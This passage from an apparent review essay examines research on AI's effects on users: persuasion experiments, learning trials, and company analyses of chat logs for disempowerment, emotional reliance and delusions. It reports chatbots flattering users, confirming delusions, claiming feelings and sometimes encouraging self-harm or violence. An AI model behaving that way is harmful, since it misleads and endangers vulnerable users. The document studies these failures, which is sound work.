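Most participants in these experiments were paid, and they gave the chatbot several minutes of attention that it might never have got otherwise. Some of that attention was voluntary. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, people could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they averaged seven. Still, most people don't seek out long political discussions with a machine. If a conversation moves opinions by nine points but only one voter in a hundred has such a conversation, the average across all voters moves by less than a tenth of a point.

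*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates, so any difference in persuasiveness could partly reflect how much time people spent on the subject. Voters outside a study also hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news, which may cancel some of a chatbot's effect.

Another limitation of Google DeepMind's experiments is that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented. Participants knew nothing about them beforehand and could not look them up, because the rules forbade leaving the browser window. People with their own savings at stake would have more reason to check and more ways to do so. The researchers had good ethical reasons for these choices, but the results describe how people decide about unfamiliar products when they can't get a second opinion.

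Most of the studies also measured opinions only once after the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied 1,035 people in manipulative dialogues, notes that its data can't show whether their beliefs stayed changed for even a few hours. The one-month follow-ups in the political studies suggest that more than half of an immediate effect may disappear.

Chatbots could also influence people more in real use than in these experiments. The experiments mostly tested one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a regular user may have come to trust an assistant over hundreds of useful answers. Getting people's attention is also difficult mainly for outsiders such as political campaigns. A company that gave its assistant a hidden goal would already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about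 politics.

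## Experiments on learning and skill once AI is taken away

A survey straight after a conversation can detect a change in someone's opinion, but a change in skill is harder to detect while the person still has the assistant's help. As long as the assistant drafts the office worker's messages, they will read well whether her own writing is getting better or worse. To find out which, somebody would have to ask her to write one without it.

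Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is the change that remains after a delay and in new conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. The effect on skill depends on how much people's unaided ability changes from before a period of using AI to after it. The quality of the work they produce with AI is a poor guide to that change. Practice that feels hard, with mistakes to find and correct, often teaches people more than practice that goes smoothly, so people may learn less when an assistant removes the difficulty.

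A poor result after the AI has gone can have three causes:

- People may have lost a skill they had (deskilling). Researchers can show this only by comparing people with their own earlier, unaided results.
- They may have failed to gain a skill that practice would have given them (impaired skill formation). This requires a comparison with similar people who practised without AI.
- They may be as able as before but give up sooner. Researchers can measure this by letting people skip questions.

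Most of the experiments concern the second and third causes, so they are not evidence that AI makes people forget what they know.

### Maths practice at a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

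The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot that used GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third set had a guided tutor that used the same model, with instructions to give hints rather than whole solutions. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

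| Estimated average score out of 100 | Practice, with AI if available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse than those who had used only textbooks, a difference of about five points out of 100. Pupils who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the textbook group. The tutor's safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but the exam showed no extra learning from the much higher practice scores.

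An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks at why. Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot mostly asked for the answer, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. If they had studied its faulty reasoning, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, but there was no clear sign of this. They also seem to have missed its arithmetic slips as often as its mistakes in logic, although they knew enough arithmetic to catch them. Both findings suggest that they were copying its answers. A current model would get far more of these problems right, but pupils would probably learn little more by copying from it.

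The comparison between the two chatbots shows that a developer can avoid much of the harm by changing a model's instructions, without training a new model. It doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because the guided tutor also had the correct solutions.

The pupils misjudged their own progress. Those with the guided tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. Those with the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so their own sense of progress would have given them no reason to stop copying.

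### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 American adults, who could skip any question without penalty.

In the first trial, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a user who typed "answer?" got the right one immediately. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had had access to the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

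The true gap is probably smaller, because the study's exclusions removed many of the weakest people from the group without AI but few from the group with it. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all. But people with the AI could pass this test without knowing how to do fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it.

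The second trial, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The researchers then excluded almost equal shares of both groups. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so that both groups were interrupted in the same way. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The difference is statistically significant but only about a third as large as in the first trial. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

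In the third trial, 201 people answered eight reading questions of the kind used in American college admission tests. One group had access to AI for the first five questions, and everyone answered the last three alone. On those three, people who had started with AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

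These adults could already do simple fractions, and they are unlikely to have forgotten how in a quarter of an hour. They had either missed some useful practice or tried less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. A simpler explanation is that wrong answers in the fraction trials carried no penalty, and someone who has just watched a machine solve a dozen fractions may see little point in doing three more by hand. That would still be a loss of persistence, but it might not appear in an exam or at work.

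### Learning a new programming tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 professional and freelance programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant that used GPT-4o and could write the entire solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

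The programmers who had been given the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a typical programmer with it, and fixing those errors was probably part of how people learned. The lower scores on finding errors matter for programmers who now mostly check AI-written code, because that is the skill they need.

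The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. But the researchers had predicted a gap in advance, and a pilot study with 20 people had found a larger one.

In the first of Shen and Tamkin's earlier pilots, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also asked online participants not to use outside help, and cheating in either group could have distorted their results.

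### Puzzles, a board game and brain activity

People who have used AI don't always do worse once it is taken away. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles that involved using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first. For a 20-minute middle phase, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group had no help, while the other two could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. One of these two groups had to give up more for this help than the other. The researchers then took the help away.

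In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate. People who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had never had help took 92. All three groups had improved since the start, so the AI may have slowed people's progress but didn't reverse it. The paper also reports that people who had asked for help did worse afterwards than people who hadn't. That comparison is much weaker, because people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask.

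*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports a similar result for a board game. In this October 2026 experiment, AI helped people while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later games without it. Among the people who had the AI, those who played better with it tended to play worse alone (correlation −0.31).

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) has had more press attention than most of these trials. In the study, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while sensors on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to a summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what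 they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

The first three sessions measured people while they were using the tools. People who write less of an essay can be expected to do less mental work and remember less of the text. Only the fourth session tested what happened when ChatGPT users had to write alone. Just 18 people took part in it, and some of them were switching from writing alone to using ChatGPT. The summary reports lingering effects, but the sample is too small to show how large or reliable they are.

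Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026, *Comment on*) criticise the study's small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results, and question whether others could reproduce its analyses. Scientists quoted in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also warned against reading too much into the study. The trials with pupils and programmers are better evidence about learning, because they measured what people could do.

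### Students and workers who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a gain in learning from AI use. It gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool, and most of them chose ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they returned for another test and another essay, which they hadn't been told to expect.

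Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cheating may explain some of the first gain, about a fifth by Contractor and Reyes's estimate, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating on that test doesn't explain the later gain.

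Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments and also found that AI raised learning, by 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. That average is probably too high. Fan cites an analysis of AI in maths education that found substantial publication bias, with studies that had disappointing results less likely to be published. Many of the experiments also tested specially designed tutors rather than the ordinary chatbots most students use. Still, the average makes it hard to argue that AI generally stops people learning.

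Some workers have also kept what they learned with AI, though evidence from workplaces is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Shen and Tamkin cite another in which consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but not after it was taken away. The consultants hadn't learned to do the analysis themselves, though they hadn't become worse at anything either.

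### Asking for answers or for explanations

Many researchers think the outcome depends on whether people ask an AI for answers or for help in understanding. Liu and colleagues asked participants in their second trial how they had used the AI.

| Use of AI during practice | People | Problems later solved alone | Problems later skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
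| Had access but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The harm seems to be concentrated among people who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, and the table suggests that their choices reflected differences between them. Those who ignored the AI solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it, although both groups had practised alone. An unused sidebar is very unlikely to have made people better at fractions, so unless the difference is due to chance, more able or determined people were more likely to ignore the AI. Such people may also have been more likely to ask for hints than for answers. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could have missed differences in ability or motivation.

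Suppose that, without AI, the answer-seekers would have solved 72% of the problems and the hint-seekers 83%. Their combined average would then have been 77%, the same as in the group without access, and AI would have lowered both kinds of user's scores by seven points. The trial's results are as consistent with this as with harm to the answer-seekers alone. They are evidence that access to AI lowered the average, but they don't establish that asking for hints is safe.

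Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and sorted 24 of the 26 who had AI into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
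| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The programmers who asked for explanations did much better than those who didn't. However, the best result comes from two people. The others who asked for explanations scored about the same as those who had worked without AI, so for them the assistant seems at best to have done no harm. The researchers also defined the patterns after watching what people did, and programmers who ask about concepts may be quicker to learn a new tool in any case.

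To test whether it matters how learners use AI, researchers have to steer randomly chosen learners towards particular ways of using it. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that did this, for instance with a tutor that withheld answers, a set sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, including Bastani and colleagues' comparison of their two chatbots, learners who were steered away from simply collecting answers scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam results.

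This is much better evidence than the self-chosen patterns, but it still doesn't prove that doing one's own thinking makes the difference. Fan points out that researchers can randomly assign the kind of assistant but not how the learner thinks. Someone can read hints without thinking, or work carefully through a complete solution. Wu and colleagues tried to capture some of this by measuring the share of their time on a puzzle that people spent working before they asked for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved slightly more, while the number of requests made no difference. This suggests that trying first matters more than asking rarely, but people chose when to ask, and the uncertainty range for the extra improvement only just excluded zero.

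AI can also coach people by commenting on their own attempts. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their efforts and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large effect. The office worker could draft the message to her colleague herself, then ask an assistant how he might take it.

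Coaching can include direct help, and a learner who is stuck may gain nothing from struggling without it. In another trial that Fan describes, 329 students received AI feedback on their work over a semester. Those who got only reflective questions often didn't act on them, while those who got both questions and specific directions revised their work most often. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), people who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help.

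### Why the results differ

In the experiments that found harm, the AI could usually do exactly what the later test required. A pupil who has a chatbot solve an equation misses the practice the lesson was meant to provide. Students in Contractor and Reyes' study could have the AI write their essays, but they were tested on the topic, which they could learn about from the AI's explanations.

The time students spend on a task also matters. Contractor and Reyes' students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. At home, a student who finishes early can stop. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who took as long as pupils without AI scored the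 same as those pupils.

Incentives may explain some of the remaining difference. Contractor and Reyes' students could win money for what they learned, whereas the Turkish pupils' practice problems counted towards their grades, so copying a correct answer benefited them immediately. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments also differed in subject, age group and country, and none of them varied all these conditions together.

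### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour. A deficit found that soon might disappear by the next day, or it might grow if people used AI that way every day. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that neither study establishes a lasting loss of skill.

Fan describes a fairly small trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. In a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower, which suggests that poorer learning can last for weeks.

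Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work Fan also describes, analysed ten years of records from a learning platform, covering 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, as one would expect if many of them were handing their work to a chatbot. But the study compares students before and after the release, and other changes over those years could have contributed.

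People may also change how they use AI as they gain experience. Over the four sessions in the Turkish school, pupils with the guided tutor increasingly tried the problems themselves before asking for help, while most of those with the unrestricted chatbot kept asking for answers. The tools are changing too. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to type questions and fit the code into their own files, whereas current coding agents can do the whole job. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, but their experiment didn't test this.

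A trial lasting years would be hard to run because few people would agree to go without AI for that long. Fan proposes recruiting people who consent to regular tests without AI, linking their results to their usage records, and randomly varying whether their assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. Nobody would have to give up AI between tests, and researchers could see whether small differences add up.

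Such a study would also need to include people who are already skilled. Most of the experiments tested learners, so they are more relevant to a school-leaver who has never written a difficult message alone than to someone who has written them for 20 years. An experienced writer might lose little, or might slowly get worse without noticing.

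## Evidence from records of real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide what people discuss with an AI and for how long. AI companies hold records of conversations that nobody arranged for a study, including some that researchers could not ethically stage, such as a user becoming convinced of a conspiracy. Anthropic and OpenAI have analysed such records on a large scale, and academics have studied smaller collections that users gave them.

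### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for situational disempowerment (false beliefs, value judgements that aren't the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values) in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They sampled the conversations at random from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, models, not people, read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the remaining 110,233 on three scales.

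| Rating | Distorted beliefs | Outsourced value judgements | Outsourced actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | The AI helps users work out what they value | The AI helps only with technical or low-stakes tasks |
| Mild | The AI leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user asks whether to send a message now |
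| Moderate | The AI supports a questionable belief | The user asks to be told whether they are a good person | The user keeps asking what to do about important decisions |
| Severe | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

The rating for outsourced actions would probably be mild if the office worker asked once how to word a message, and moderate if she had the assistant write every reply to her colleague and sent them all unchanged.

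These ratings describe potential disempowerment, because transcripts seldom show the user's values or what happened next. This potential is not always realized, as when a patient defers to a good doctor. When a conversation had at least moderate potential, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. For beliefs, users had to state a false belief they now held or say they had acted on it. For actions, the main sign was that users expressed regret about something they had done on the AI's advice.

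Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Signs of actual distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and of actual distorted actions in 0.018%. The model found no actual distorted value judgements, which would be hard to recognise in a single conversation. The check for actual harm also covered conversations with moderate potential, so these figures don't mean that most conversations with severe potential ended in actual harm.

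If the same low rate applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture, and under 1% on software. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor measure of the risk to someone seeking personal advice.

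Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make it more likely:

- **Authority projection:** the user places the AI's judgement above their own, in extreme cases addressing it as "Master".
- **Attachment:** the user treats the AI as a close friend or romantic partner.
- **Reliance and dependency:** the user has trouble getting through the day without the AI.
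- **Vulnerability:** the user is in distress, for example because of a bereavement or a mental health crisis.

Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about one conversation in 300. Potential and actual disempowerment mostly became more common as each factor became more severe. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest links with actual disempowerment. However, the same model made all the ratings for a conversation from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have received higher ratings on everything.

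### What happened in the flagged conversations

Models also summarised the flagged conversations in groups. The AI distorted users' beliefs mainly by flattering them and confirming what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, as in the office worker's case. In one group of conversations with moderate potential, the AI called users' colleagues "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing only one side, and some users resigned or cut off contact.

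Users usually asked the AI whether they were wrong or what to say next, and seldom objected to the answer. Conversations about distorted beliefs tended to escalate, with each confirmation leading to a larger claim. Requests for moral verdicts or ready-made messages mostly did not escalate, as users came back with the next decision. The summaries are a rough guide, because the researchers noticed during development that some did not match the conversations.

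### Why rare events are hard to count

A classifier, here a model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, can be very accurate and still give a misleading count. Suppose that 500 of a million conversations are truly harmful. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the rest. These error rates are illustrative, not Anthropic's. It will flag 450 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones, so over half of its flags are false and the count is nearly double the true number. The problem shrinks as harm becomes more common:

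| Truly harmful, per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 500 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 498 | 10% |
| 80,000 | 72,000 | 460 | 0.6% |

Researchers who know the error rates can correct the count:

True rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In the first row, 0.095% of conversations are flagged, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.05%. But if f were really 0.08%, the same 950 flags would imply only about 170 harmful conversations. The correction therefore requires a very precise value of f, which is hard to measure because, when f is 0.05%, someone would have to check 2,000 harmless conversations to expect a single false flag.

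Sharma and colleagues report a much smaller validation. A person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the model's. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. That is good agreement on a subjective question, but moderate and severe are only one step apart, and the 0.076% figure depends on distinguishing them. The researchers also deliberately included many severe cases, so the test can't show how often the model wrongly flags ordinary conversations. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential, which would make the final counts too low.

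The signs of actual harm had even less validation. The researchers adjusted their instructions until the model's judgments matched theirs on a handful of examples. The group summaries for outsourced actions drew on 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If the model had wrongly flagged actual harm in 1% of those, about 130 of the roughly 270 reported cases would be false.

Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back to say so. False flags would make the rates too high, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The published range for actual distorted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, is narrow because the sample was so large, but it accounts only for sampling error and not for the model's mistakes in classifying conversations.

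In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 391,562 chat messages, with a strict threshold for the most sensitive categories. Two researchers then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 for violence.

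The difference between the rates for conversations about relationships and about software is more reliable than any of the very small percentages. A classifier would produce a rate of 8% by mistake only if it flagged harmless conversations about relationships more than a hundred times as often as in the illustration.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They analysed more than 500,000 of these, from late 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also increased that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

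The rise has several possible explanations. Personal topics became more common among rated conversations, but disempowerment potential also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole rise. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest increase. But the rates climbed over several months, and one would expect a sudden jump if the models' behaviour were the whole cause. Users may also have grown more willing to tell Claude about their problems, which would explain why signs of vulnerability rose so much.

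The people giving feedback may also have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and another 200 are complaints about faulty code. If better models halve those complaints, the same 50 conversations make up 5.6% of the total instead of 5%. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations and think several probably contributed.

### Approval from users and from a preference model

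Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to others, and this was true of all three kinds. Approval was also above average when there were signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false. It was well below average when there were signs that users' actions had actually been distorted, and those signs often included regret.

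These ratings support the worry that training on users' approval rewards the wrong behaviour. They don't show that users preferred the disempowering answer to a better one, because they weren't offered both. People who ask for a verdict on their marriage may also rate any sympathetic conversation highly.

Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a standard preference model. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites disempowerment, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 that most often drew a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times. Picking the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets would raise the share of disempowering answers if the preference model tended to score them above other answers, and lower it if it tended to score them below.

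The share hardly changed. Training with this preference model wouldn't solve the problem, but it probably wouldn't make it much worse either, though training on raw approval might. The result is uncertain because the model that graded the answers sometimes judged the same advice differently when the assistant added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has studied how often people use ChatGPT for emotional support or companionship. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and pet names. They concentrated on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day.

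Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, emotional conversations were unevenly spread, so an average across all users would hide the small group who had them often. Most people showed most of the signs rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues followed heavy users for up to three months. Most showed little change or a decline in signs of emotion, while a small group showed an increase. The researchers couldn't tell whether the AI or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

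The company's records can also give a false picture of a product feature's effect. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT, the AI's replies showed emotional signs more often in text. The difference in the records may therefore be due more to who chooses to speak to ChatGPT, and about what, than to the voice itself.

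The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did had more conversations with emotional signs, which suggests that the classifiers were measuring something real. The respondents may not be representative, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, while the advanced voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

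### Signs of crisis and emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The percentages below are OpenAI's. Platformer calculated the numbers of people from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
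|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The share of messages in the second row also includes vaguer hints of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI accepts some false flags to catch more real cases, but doesn't say how many flags were false.

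These figures are shares of users, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's, which are shares of conversations. If 1,000 users each have ten conversations in a week, and only one of those 10,000 conversations is worrying, the rate is 0.1% of users but 0.01% of conversations. The two companies were also looking for different things.

The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Any service with 800 million users will have many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some may have turned to ChatGPT for help and received it. With so many users in crisis, much depends on the quality of its replies. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. But the clinicians who rated replies sometimes disagreed about which were good, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

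OpenAI also added emotional reliance and signs of delusion or mania to its standard tests of new models. The test cases are chosen to be difficult, so a model's error rate on them is a poor guide to its error rate in ordinary use. In later updates, OpenAI described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over many messages. If OpenAI starts using similar methods for its own counts, the reported rates could rise simply because it notices more cases. The company warned in 2025 that its future measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

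### Chat logs from people with delusional experiences

Moore and colleagues labelled 391,562 messages from just 19 people, who had experienced psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Because the researchers had the full text, they could examine exchanges that companies report only as percentages.

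The researchers found participants through a public survey about harm from chatbots, through journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. They then left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions. Every log in the study therefore contains delusions. The researchers could have collected the same 19 logs whether there were a few dozen such cases or hundreds of thousands, so the logs can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

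In these logs, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot suggested that it was conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of its messages, and gave the user or their ideas grand importance in 37.5%. More than 70% of its messages counted as sycophantic, a broad category that includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener might. Without logs from similar people who had no delusions, it is unclear how unusual these rates are.

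The chatbot responded inconsistently when users wrote about suicide, self-harm or violence. It discouraged suicide or self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It discouraged violent thoughts in only 16.7% of cases, and the paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. Each percentage is based on fewer than 100 messages from a few people, but even one reply that encourages suicide is a serious failure.

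Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic. Jared Moore, who led the study, was similarly cautious about delusions, saying that chatbots appeared to feed them or at least contribute to them, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026).

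Researchers can also use old logs to test new models. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The chatbots' replies still showed behaviour associated with such spirals. This test is more realistic than one with a single invented message, because the histories are long and a real person wrote the user's side. But an older chatbot wrote the other side, and a newer one might have steered the conversation elsewhere long before the point at which it was tested.

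### What the records leave out

Chat logs don't show what users do after a conversation. Someone may write "perfect, I'll send this" and then decide not to, or say nothing and act on the advice the next day. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user came back every night with the same worry. Moore and colleagues had much longer histories, and in related work they interviewed many of the same people, whose accounts matched their logs. Similar interviews with ordinary users would also be useful, because those users might describe good outcomes that the logs don't record.

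Logs also can't show what people would have done without AI. A man who believes his neighbours are watching him might have found people online who agreed with him, or a friend who talked him out of it. Without an assistant, the office worker might have written a worse message or asked her sister to write it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages have no comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot, so they don't measure how much harm AI adds.

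Rates may be quite different on services whose companies publish no data. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary between services because models behave differently and attract different users. Attachment could be far more common on a companion app designed for romance than on Claude.ai, where many people come for help with software. People who run a model on their own computer may leave no record that any company could study.

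When developers publish, they are studying their own products, and they decide what counts as harm, which weeks to examine and whether to release the results. Both companies have published unflattering figures, which is evidence against the suspicion that they release only results that make them look good. Anthropic also used Claude to judge conversations with Claude, and a model that agrees with users too readily may also be worse at detecting the same fault in another version of itself.

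Outsiders can't repeat these analyses without the conversations, but both companies have published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so other developers could apply them to their own records. Moore and colleagues want companies to also share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases, which might reveal early warning signs that are missing from the most serious cases.

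## Evidence from workplaces and surveys

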